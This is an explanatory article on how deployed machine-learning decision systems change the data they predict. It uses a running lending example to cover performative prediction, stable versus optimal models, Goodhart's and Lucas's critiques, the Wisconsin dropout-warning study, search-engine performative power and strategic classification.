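# Incentives and feedback loops after machine-learning decision systems are deployed

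## What changes when a decision system is put to use

A machine-learning decision system uses records of past cases to make decisions about new ones. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to rank candidates, police forces to direct patrols, and online shops to set prices. The decision-maker is the organisation that deploys the system and acts on its output, and the decision subject is the person or firm it decides about. These decisions can change how their subjects behave. Borrowers, for example, can see or guess how a lender decides, and they change what they do because they care about the result. Their changed behaviour then becomes part of the data the lender uses to build its next model. A feedback loop is a cycle like this, in which a system's decisions change the people or the data that shape its later decisions.

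A hypothetical lender offers one-year loans of £1,000 and asks for £1,100 back. It has trained a model on records of several thousand past borrowers, which include their income, card balances, years in the same job, and whether they repaid. The model gives each applicant a score, with higher scores for those more likely to repay. Of the past borrowers who scored between 600 and 619, 9 per cent defaulted. If defaulters pay back nothing, a loan in that band returns 0.91 × £1,100 = £1,001 on average, a gain of £1. Between 580 and 599, the default rate was 12 per cent and the average return £968, a loss of £32. The lender therefore decides to lend only to applicants who score at least 600. This is a decision rule, meaning a mapping from what the lender observes about a subject to a decision.

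### The same-distribution assumption

The lender's model comes from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Each case z consists of features x (what the lender sees at application) and an outcome y (repaid or not), and cases come from some probability distribution D. A model with parameters θ incurs a loss ℓ(θ; z) on each case, large when the prediction is far off. Its risk is the average loss over the distribution:

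Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D

Training looks for the θ with the lowest risk on past data. The lender expects this θ to do about as well on future cases because it assumes they come from the same D. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that influence their own targets, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that this formulation does not allow for a model changing the process that generates the data.

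The assumption may hold well enough while the model is still being tested. Once the lender starts using the model to turn people down, D begins to change, which can happen for at least four reasons.

First, applicants adjust. Suppose someone with 590 points discovers that moving a card balance elsewhere for a week adds 20 points to their score. Their chance of repaying doesn't change. If 100 applicants from the 580–599 band do this and join 300 who belong in the band above, the lender should expect 12 defaults from the 100 and 27 from the 300. That is 39 defaults on 400 loans, or 9.75 per cent, and the lender now loses about £7 a loan where it used to break even.

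Refused applicants leave no repayment record. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that a lender's later data may contain only the loans it approved. If the model wrongly scores a group of sound borrowers at 570 and the lender refuses them, those data will not show the error.

The price of the loan can also change the outcome, and Fybish and Susnjak open their review with this case. Suppose the model predicts 15 per cent default for a group whose rate, on the usual terms, is 9 per cent. To break even at 15 per cent, the lender must ask for £1,176 back instead of £1,100. Some borrowers who would have repaid the smaller sum cannot manage the extra £76, and 12 per cent of the group default. This partly confirms the lender's prediction, but the lender cannot tell from these loans alone that its higher price caused some of the defaults.

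Rival lenders also react. Suppose one notices that a salaried teacher and a freelancer with irregular income both score 640 and pay the same for a loan, so it offers the teacher a cheaper one. As borrowers like the teacher leave, the first lender's applicants at 640 become riskier on average, even though no individual has changed.

In the notation above, D becomes D(θ), a distribution that depends on which model the lender deploys. The function from models to distributions is called the distribution map.

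### Shifts that would have happened anyway

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the lender. For example, a factory closes, unemployment rises, and the default rate in the 600–619 band rises from 9 to 11 per cent. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of shift exogenous, and they call a shift endogenous if it results from decisions or actions based on the model. The distinction depends on whether the change would have happened if the lender had never used the rule.

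The two can look identical on a monitoring chart, but they call for different treatment. After the factory closure, the lender can retrain on recent loans, and the new model will face roughly the conditions it was trained on. If the rise comes from applicants who inflate their balances, the retrained model is a new rule, and applicants may respond by manipulating something else, which would change the data again. One way to tell the causes apart is to apply the rule in randomly chosen branches and keep the old procedure in the rest, because the closure affects both groups, while applicants have a reason to inflate their balances only where the rule applies. This comparison is unreliable if applicants shop around between branches, or if rivals respond to the lender as a whole.

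In a covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but an applicant with given features remains as likely to repay as before. A published cutoff that discourages people with low scores from applying would cause this. In a concept shift, the relation between features and repayment changes, as when a more expensive loan pushes people into default. Balance-parking causes some of both, because more applicants score 600 and those who do are less likely to repay than before.

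### Some terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices. An *agent* is anyone who chooses among actions and has a stake in the result, such as the lender or an applicant. An *incentive* is whatever makes one action more worthwhile than another. The prospect of a loan, for example, gives an applicant with 590 points a reason to gain ten more. In *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, Slee (2019) ties the strength of that incentive to how much effort or money it takes to change how one presents oneself, how much the change affects the output, and how serious the consequences are. Slee concludes that a pilot project will not reveal the problem of people adapting to the system, because its output has few consequences for them and they only start working on their presentation when the system operates at scale.

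A *best response* is the action that serves an agent best, given what the others do. If the cutoff is 600 and 20 extra points cost £15, the best response for an applicant at 590 is to buy them, while for applicants at 540 and 700 it is to keep their money.

In an *equilibrium*, every party's action is a best response to the others'. If the lender realises that applicants are buying points and raises the cutoff to 620, applicants with honest scores from 600 to 619 must buy points to get a loan they could previously get without buying any. Those below 600 can't reach 620 even by buying points, and those at 620 or above don't need to. The lender is again lending to the people it wanted, so it has no reason to move the cutoff, and no applicant gains by acting differently. This equilibrium is unattractive because the same people get loans as at the start, but some good borrowers have each spent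 £15.

In a *repeated game*, the same parties interact more than once and can base their conduct on what happened before, so a borrower may repay a small loan this year partly to get a larger one next year. In a *leader–follower game*, or Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one party commits first and the others respond. For example, the lender publishes its cutoff, and then applicants decide whether to buy points. A lender that understands this chooses a rule to suit the applicants the rule will produce, who may differ from those in its files. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the best attainable model under feedback as a game with the decision-maker as leader and the population as follower. A lender that simply retrains on whatever data arrive gives up the leader's advantage, because it reacts to applicants' behavior instead of anticipating it.

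### The problem before machine learning

Social scientists debated forecasts that change what they predict long before machine-learning credit models existed. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself.

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case. He imagined a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation "evoking a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". Predictions in astronomy do not have this effect, since predicting that Halley's comet will return does not influence its orbit.

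Merton applied the self-fulfilling prophecy mainly to race. White American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that strikes opened up, which the unionists could then cite as evidence. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, pointing out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. A lender can't get this kind of evidence from its own files unless it changes its lending rule. Merton mentioned the reverse case, a "suicidal prophecy" that defeats itself, only in a footnote. Later writers rediscovered or renamed his idea several times, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, and machine-learning researchers now use one of the later names, performativity.

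In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued against Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail. A private forecast does not affect the outcome, but a public forecast p produces an outcome R(p), and it comes true if R(p) = p. In the lending example, a forecast of 15 per cent default, with the loan price that goes with it, produced 12 per cent. Suppose that a forecast of 5 per cent, with cheaper loans, produces 7 per cent, and that a forecast of 9 per cent produces 9 per cent and so comes true when lenders use it.

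Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the general argument. The forecast p and the outcome R(p) both lie between 0 and 1, so the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If R is continuous, with no jumps, the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one value of p.

This guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be more. Merton's bank plausibly has two, since "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" can both come true if depositors believe them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find the right number the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and may never learn it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, answers much of this objection for cases in which forecasts influence outcomes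 but not features. In those cases, a learner can find accurate forecasts by issuing them, observing the outcomes and adjusting, without knowing R in advance and even where R jumps. But forecasts that are accurate in this sense can be nearly useless. Perdomo constructs a case in which forecasts match outcomes on every test but account for none of the variation in them. For a lender, this would mean predicted default rates that pass every test but don't help tell one borrower from another.

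By the 1970s the argument had moved from forecasting to control. In a 1975 discussion of monetary targets, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once it is used for control (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). A central bank might find that one measure of the money supply tracks spending, and try to restrain spending by restraining that measure. Banks and their customers then move into assets that the measure leaves out, and it no longer tracks spending well. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the original regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when the data were gathered.

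In Merton's case, acting on a false belief makes it look better, whereas in Goodhart's a true regularity looks worse once someone acts on it. A lender therefore can't judge its rule's effect from the model's accuracy after deployment, because more expensive loans may lower the error rate while parked balances raise it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in 1976 that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In a schooling experiment in Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores lost their meaning and the teaching got worse. Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal. A lender that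 paid branch managers for low default within twelve months would face the same problem, because some managers would roll over bad loans in the eleventh month to postpone default.

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, also from 1976, supplied a mechanism. The coefficients in a statistical model of the economy summarise how people and firms make decisions, such as when to invest. Those decisions depend on their expectations, which depend on policy. A change of policy therefore changes the coefficients, and a model estimated under the old policy predicts the effects of the new one incorrectly.

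One of his examples is a tax credit for investment. Earlier estimates had treated the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects it to vanish next year has a reason to invest now, and in Lucas's calculation a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one has about 4.5 times the effect that the permanent-credit method implies. (He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would bring the ratio down somewhat.)

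Lucas found the problem only occasionally significant for short-term forecasting under an unchanged policy, and he expected forecasts to keep improving. The problem becomes fundamental when someone uses such a model to compare policies. Similarly, the lender's model may predict repayment very well at a cutoff of 600 and a price of £1,100, but predict poorly what would happen at a cutoff of 580 or a price of £1,200.

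Lucas also went further than Goodhart by specifying when people's responses can be predicted, which is when they know the rule and can count on it. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". This advice is hard for a decision-maker to follow when people can use their knowledge of the rule to cheat. Slee notes that Google keeps its search algorithms secret partly to stop the optimisation industry from gaming them.

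Deploying a model can create feedback in several ways. A decision can change the outcome that the model predicts, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. Subjects can change what the model observes, either by gaming it or by improving the quality it measures, and a signal that anyone can easily acquire may stop separating good subjects from bad. The decision-maker's choices also determine which outcomes it can record. A system that deals with the same people repeatedly may change what they want, and they may change their behaviour now to influence how it treats them later. Other decision-makers may respond with their own models or adopt the same one.

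## Predictions that alter what they predict

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formalised the lender's problem mathematically and named it performative prediction, meaning prediction in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself an apology. A lender that forecasts a high default rate and prices its loans to match likewise affects its borrowers. The framework also covers applicants who change their features to get a loan, a special case that computer scientists study as strategic classification.

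### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning compares all models on the same data. In performative prediction, each model faces the data that its own deployment would produce. If D(θ) is the distribution that follows from deploying model θ, the performative risk of θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The model θ appears twice, because it makes the predictions and also affects the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces:

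θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

Unlike optimality, stability holds the data fixed at D(θ_PS) while the candidate models vary. A lender that deploys a stable model, collects new loans and retrains on them will get the same model back. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, value stability because it ends the cycle in which each retraining shifts the data and so prompts another. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, add that stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, whereas optimal models are what a leader, who moves first, would choose.

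Suppose the lender also forecasts how many days late a group of borrowers will pay, and charges them a fee proportional to the forecast. The fee makes it harder to pay on time. When the lender forecasts θ days, the borrowers pay 10 + 0.5θ days late on average. The loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², where z is the actual number of days late, so the best forecast for any fixed set of data is the mean of z.

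The lender starts with a forecast of 0 days, charges no fee, and sees an average of 10 days. It retrains and forecasts 10, and the average rises to 15. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each retraining halves the distance to 20, where the forecast and the average agree.

If the fee hurts more, so that the average is 10 + 1.2θ, the forecasts go 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing.

### Why retraining settles down in one case and not in the other

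The main theorem of the 2020 paper separates the two cases using three quantities. The first is the sensitivity of the distribution map, ε, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′

W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If you picture each distribution as a pile of earth, W₁ is the smallest average distance you have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. In the first version of the example, raising the forecast by a day makes every borrower half a day later, so ε is 0.5.

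The other two quantities describe the loss. Its smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss (its gradient with respect to θ) changes when a data point moves by one unit. Its strong convexity, γ, is the least rate at which that slope rises as θ increases, so a large γ means the loss curves up sharply from its minimum. For half the squared error, the slope is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1.

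The theorem is that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

To see why, take two models that are one unit apart. The data they produce are at most ε apart, so the average slope of the loss at any given θ differs by at most βε between the two datasets. Retraining sets θ to the value where the average slope is zero. Because the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ, moving θ by at most βε/γ cancels the difference. The two retrained models are therefore at most βε/γ apart. If that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge to the same model from any starting point. The ratio is 0.5 in the first version of the example and 1.2 in the second.

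Hardt and Mendler-Dünner regard the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the argument of Simon and of Grunberg and Modigliani that some public forecast comes true. The theorem also gives a way to reach a stable model. It holds even if the model can't predict well, because a stable model only has to be the best of those available.

A stable model can exist even when retraining doesn't reach it. With the slope of 1.2, there is one at −50, since 10 + 1.2 × (−50) = −50, though this would mean that borrowers pay fifty days early. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from −50 by 1.2, so the model moves further away.

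The lender might try to force convergence by penalising large forecasts. Adding ¼θ² to the loss raises γ to 1.5 and lowers the ratio to 0.8, so retraining converges to a forecast of 33.3 days. At that forecast, borrowers are on average 50 days late, so the model is stable but its forecast is more than two weeks too low. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such a penalty may remove the equilibria that mattered.

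They also ask whether a method other than retraining could find stable models when the ratio is above 1. With one parameter and a known linear response, school algebra is enough. With many parameters, they prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once the ratio exceeds 1 by a small amount that depends on the precision required. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general way to find it. Computing Nash equilibria is a well-known example. The result holds even for squared-error loss and data that respond linearly to the model, as in the lender's example. For ratios still closer to 1 they give an efficient algorithm, so the problem changes abruptly from easy to hard as the ratio rises.

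Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, this worst-case result means that no fast method works on all such problems. A particular lender with a particular population may still have a problem that is easy to solve.

### A stable model can be the wrong one

Go back to the slope of 0.5, where retraining works, and suppose that the fee also makes borrowers less alike. Some can absorb it and others fall far behind, so that the variance of their lateness is 2θ. The best forecast for fixed data is still the mean, so retraining still ends at 20. But the performative risk is now half the variance plus half the squared gap between forecast and mean:

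PR(θ) = θ + ½(10 − 0.5θ)²

At the stable forecast of 20 days, the gap between the forecast and the average lateness is zero, and the risk is 20. The risk is lowest at a forecast of 16 days, where borrowers are 18 days late on average. The two-day gap adds 2 to the risk, but the smaller variance reduces it by 4, so the total is 18.

A lender that started at the optimal forecast would not stay there if it kept retraining:

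| Forecast deployed | Mean lateness | Variance | Performative risk | Lowest risk any forecast could have on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 32 | 18 | 16 |
| 18 | 19 | 36 | 18.5 | 18 |
| 19 | 19.5 | 38 | 19.125 | 19 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

An analyst finds that the forecast of 16 days is two days too low and calculates that raising it to 18 would cut the risk from 18 to 16. The lender makes the change, but the risk rises to 18.5 because the higher fee has changed the borrowers. At each later step, the analyst again calculates a reduction and the risk again rises, reaching its highest level when retraining has nothing left to correct. The stable and optimal models may be close together when performative effects are weak, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, but in general neither property implies the other.

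Perdomo proved that accurate forecasts can be learned, but these forecasts can have the same weakness in a more extreme form. One of his learning methods keeps a tally of past errors, giving most weight to cases and forecasts similar to the present one. It picks a forecast that makes the tally zero, or 0 or 1 if the tally never crosses zero. This keeps errors in one direction from building up, however the outcomes respond. The final forecaster draws at random from the rules used along the way, and its remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

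His example of an accurate but useless forecast has a single yes-or-no outcome. The true probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast probability p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. Alternating at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, because the outcome then happens half the time. Its squared error is about ¼, the same as for guessing a coin toss, and no forecast in this setting does worse. A forecast of 0 would have a squared error of 0.01, because the outcome would then happen only 1 per cent of the time.

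A forecast of 1 also has an error of 0.01. If the outcome is default, a lender that minimises performative risk has no reason to prefer a world where almost nobody defaults to one where almost everybody does. Squared error rewards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good. Perdomo points out that the decision-maker can choose a different loss that rewards the outcome itself, but someone must then decide which outcomes are wanted.

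### Forecasts of death and forecasts of readmission

Medical predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and Fybish and Susnjak give an example of each. Doctors may use a mortality model to judge whether further treatment is futile. If it predicts a high risk of death, they may replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient may die because of that decision. A readmission model predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. A high score prompts follow-up care, which may prevent the predicted readmission.

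Suppose a mortality model gives 100 patients a 90 per cent chance of dying, when only 60 of them would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, and 90 die, including 30 who would have lived with full treatment. The forecast matches the recorded death rate. If the doctors had ignored the model and treated everyone fully, 60 would have died and the model would have looked badly miscalibrated. Now suppose a readmission model gives 100 patients a 40 per cent chance of returning, and follow-up visits prevent half of the expected readmissions. Only 20 patients return, so the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. A hospital that kept whichever model was more accurate after deployment would keep the mortality model and drop the readmission model.

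Fybish and Susnjak use the mortality model and its hypothetical figures to illustrate a mechanism, not to estimate how often it causes deaths. As with the lender's rule, accuracy after deployment can't show whether the forecast increases deaths. To test this, the hospital could show the forecast to a randomly chosen group of doctors and withhold it from the others. In the example, 90 of every 100 such patients would die if their doctors saw the forecast, compared with 60 if they didn't.

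Retraining the readmission model makes things worse. In the new data, the patients the hospital visited return only 20 per cent of the time, so the retrained model gives them a low score. The hospital then stops visiting them and 40 per cent return, so the next model gives them a high score again.

The 2020 paper contains a simplified version of this cycle, in which the outcome is 0 if a forecast between 0 and 1 is above ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely, and no forecast is stable. The convergence theorem does not apply because a tiny change in the forecast around ½ can switch the outcome from 1 to 0, so no finite ε bounds the outcome's sensitivity to the forecast.

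This limitation is serious because hospitals, schools and lenders commonly act on cutoffs. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the theorem's restrictions on how models influence data "patently false in practice".

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Cutoffs help researchers measure the effect of acting on a prediction. People just above and just below a cutoff are much alike but are treated differently, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the treatment. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, to study the Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's education department launched in 2012. The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income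 and school size, to estimate whether each middle-school pupil would graduate from high school on time. It then used score cutoffs to sort pupils into risk categories. The department hoped that schools would help high-risk pupils graduate on time despite the prediction.

The data covered more than 200,000 pupils from 2013 to 2021. The system ranked them well. Nearly 97 per cent of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those it labelled high-risk. The state's overall rate is around 90 per cent.

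The system's effect on graduation is much less certain. The comparison at the cutoff suggests that the high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12. The system may have helped a good deal or not at all, and looking only at schools that actively used it leaves the same uncertainty. Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin data as a real case of outcomes jumping at a cutoff. The data are weak evidence of such a jump because the interval includes zero, although the general point about cutoffs doesn't depend on Wisconsin.

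One plausible reason for a small effect is that schools did little differently because of the predictions. The department recommended that schools look first at high-risk pupils, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded which interventions followed. In that case, the system's good accuracy partly reflects how little the predictions helped pupils. If schools had successfully helped most of the pupils it flagged, far more than 70 per cent would have graduated, and the label would have looked much less informative.

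Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Within a school, features such as test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to graduation, and most of the predictive information was in the characteristics of schools and districts. They argue that giving help according to those characteristics alone would have raised graduation by at least as much as using individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn against applying this to places with a different social make-up, such as New York City, but in Wisconsin the extra accuracy of individual scores probably did not increase the number of graduates.

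### How much a platform can move its users

The strength of the feedback also depends on who is predicting. If a small lender overprices a group of borrowers, they can go elsewhere. If a lender with most of the market does so, more of them pay the higher price, and their default rate changes. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this influence in *Performative Power* (2022). It compares what the decision-maker does now, a₀, with a set A of other things it could do:

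PP = the largest value, over all a in A, of the average over people of E‖z(a₀) − z(a)‖

z(a) is a person's outcome if the decision-maker takes action a. Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that the decision-maker could cause by switching to one of the alternative actions. This value depends on which alternatives and which outcome the investigator chooses.

An earlier study of search advertising illustrates the measure. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, a small increase in absolute terms but 21 per cent of the second slot's average click rate. Since the search company can do more than swap two slots, 0.0048 is a lower limit on the company's power.

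*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment that measured the power of search engines. A dispute over Google prompted the experiment. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service, which it displayed prominently while moving rivals down the results. The European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Part of the case depended on how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down.

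The researchers wrote an extension for the Chrome browser that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. The changes were mild because an experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week, since users were sensitive to the worse results.

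The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants. It recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625 after discarding those from each participant's first four days and from any pages the extension could not reliably rearrange. Almost 99 per cent of the clicks were on Google.

The top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over that result's clicks is at least 0.27. On pages where Google displays shopping boxes, a one-place demotion combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent. This last figure is less secure because those pages were only 3.2 per cent of the data. Another limitation is that the researchers recruited the participants personally,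 although the Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place move in British data.

The experiment also showed that a ranking can be stable without being the best one. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. A search engine that re-ranked its results by clicks would therefore have kept nearly any of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. Google's own order was still better than the others, since its top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. Click data from only the order already in use could not have shown this.

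### When nobody knows the distribution map

Palacio-Vera's objection that forecasters may never learn how people respond to a forecast applies to the whole framework. The lender knows what happened under the models it has deployed, but not what would have happened under the others. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore classify situations by how much the decision-maker knows. If it can simulate how people will respond, it can search for a nearly optimal model before deploying anything. The search is harder if it can only deploy models and observe the responses.

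How much the objection matters depends on whether the aim is stability or optimality. The lender can check that a model is stable using only the data from that model's own deployment, but to check that it is optimal, the lender would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would have produced. Suppose the lender has tried forecasts of 10 and 20 days and seen means of 15 and 20 and variances of 20 and 40, respectively. If it assumes that the mean and variance both change linearly with the forecast, it can calculate that the best forecast is 16, which it has never tried. But the two sets of data don't show that these relationships are linear, and if they curve between 10 and 20, the best forecast may be quite different.

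Researchers have largely removed the need to know how people respond to a model in order to achieve stability, as long as the decision-maker may choose at random among several models. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss over time comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the decision-maker picks with equal probability from the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. This means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produces.

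This works even for the forecast that alternated between 0 and 1 forever. If the forecaster retrains on the average of all outcomes so far, instead of only the latest one, the forecasts go 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and converge to ½. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, but the average loss tends to ¼, and no fixed forecast can do better on a series of half ones and half zeros.

Each of these rounds requires releasing a new model, which can be far harder than collecting data. Farina and Perdomo describe a platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their second method needs far fewer releases when the required precision is high. The number of releases grows with the number of parameters and the logarithm of the precision, so for a given number of parameters, each tenfold increase in precision adds about the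 same number of releases.

Neither method finds the optimal model. Perdomo's coin-toss forecaster is also a stable mixture, yet it has the highest possible performative risk in its setting. A lender that uses a mixture may give two identical applicants different answers because it drew different models for them.

The basic framework also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first they had met, which is not true of borrowers who remember last year's rule. Farina and Perdomo extend their stability result for mixtures to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. Memory still makes it harder for a lender to find the optimal model, because what the lender learns from trying a forecast of 16 this year may depend on the fees it charged last year.

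## Gaming a decision rule and improving to meet it

Strategic classification is more specific than the theory of performative prediction, because it predicts what applicants will do from what a loan is worth to them and what it costs to change their features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a leader–follower game between a Jury, which publishes a decision rule, and a Contestant, who may then change his features. The paper's first example is school admissions. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so a school might count the books at home when it decides whom to admit. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads.

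Let c(x, x′) be the cost of changing one's features from x to x′, and let f(x′) be 1 if the rule accepts x′ and 0 if it refuses. If acceptance is worth 1, the best response for a subject who starts at x is

the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

A subject whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. Anyone else makes the least burdensome change that would get them accepted, unless that burden outweighs the benefit of acceptance. The Jury, which sets the rule, wants its decisions to match the quality subjects had before they changed anything.

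### Raising the cutoff

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every applicant and each fake point of score costs 0.01. An applicant will then buy up to 100 points, assuming that those who would exactly break even also buy. If the lender publishes its cutoff of 600, everyone with an honest score of 500 or more gets a loan, including many on whom it loses money. If it publishes 700 instead, only applicants with honest scores of 600 or more will find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff. But an applicant at 650 has to spend 0.50 on fake points, and one at 600 has to spend 1, the whole value of the loan.

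The lender can correct its rule so easily because the costs in this example are separable, which means that they have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

This cost is an amount that depends on where the subject ends up, minus an amount that depends on where the subject starts. Every subject who has to move therefore chooses the accepted position where the first amount is lowest. Whatever else the rule contains, it accepts the subjects whose starting positions make the cost of that move low enough, so the Jury only has to choose one number. Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples, even when the true boundary between good and bad subjects is too complicated to learn efficiently.

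With other cost functions, the easiest way to meet a rule varies from person to person, and accepting one more combination of features may let in many people who started with different features and changed them to match. Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating the best rule is then NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Anagnostides and colleagues later showed that it is also hard to find a rule that no small change would improve. No method can always find one in polynomial time unless P = PLS, where PLS is a class of local-search problems that many computer scientists believe to be hard.

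A rough estimate of the costs may be enough. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the cost estimates were well off and there was only a little gaming. But they simulated the spammers' responses, so we don't know from this test how real spammers would have reacted.

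### Who pays for the higher cutoff

At a cutoff of 700, the lender is as accurate as it would be if nobody could fake a score, so measuring only accuracy would miss what honest applicants spend. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this spending as the social burden, the average cost to a qualified person of being accepted. They prove that if a lender raises its accuracy above what it gets by ignoring gaming, the social burden also rises. The most accurate cutoff has the highest burden of any that a lender would sensibly consider. They recommend a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one, and leave the exact choice to context.

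Their proof assumes that the difficulty of a change depends only on how likely the person looks to repay before and after it. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) allow some features to be easier to change than others. A student can take a course to raise a test score but can't change last year's grades. They also let the difficulty differ between an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B.

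In the lending example, suppose that raising a score by one point costs members of group A 0.01 and members of group B 0.02, perhaps because members of B have no spare cash to move between accounts. Members of B can then afford to raise their scores by only 50 points. Suppose also that an honest score of 600 means the same in both groups, and that qualified applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 800.

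| Published cutoff | Lowest honest score that gets a loan, A | Lowest honest score that gets a loan, B | Social burden, A | Social burden, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 550 | 0 | 0 |
| 650 | 550 | 600 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 675 | 575 | 625 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 700 | 600 | 650 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A cutoff of 700 is right for group A, but it refuses qualified members of B with scores from 600 to 649. Lowering the cutoff to 650 makes it right for B but accepts unqualified members of A. Any cutoff in between makes both mistakes. Hu and colleagues find that when one group's costs are higher, the lender's best rule errs in favour of A and against B, even if the lender knows everybody's costs. Separate cutoffs would solve the problem, but a lender can rarely set its rules by group, especially where the law protects the group.

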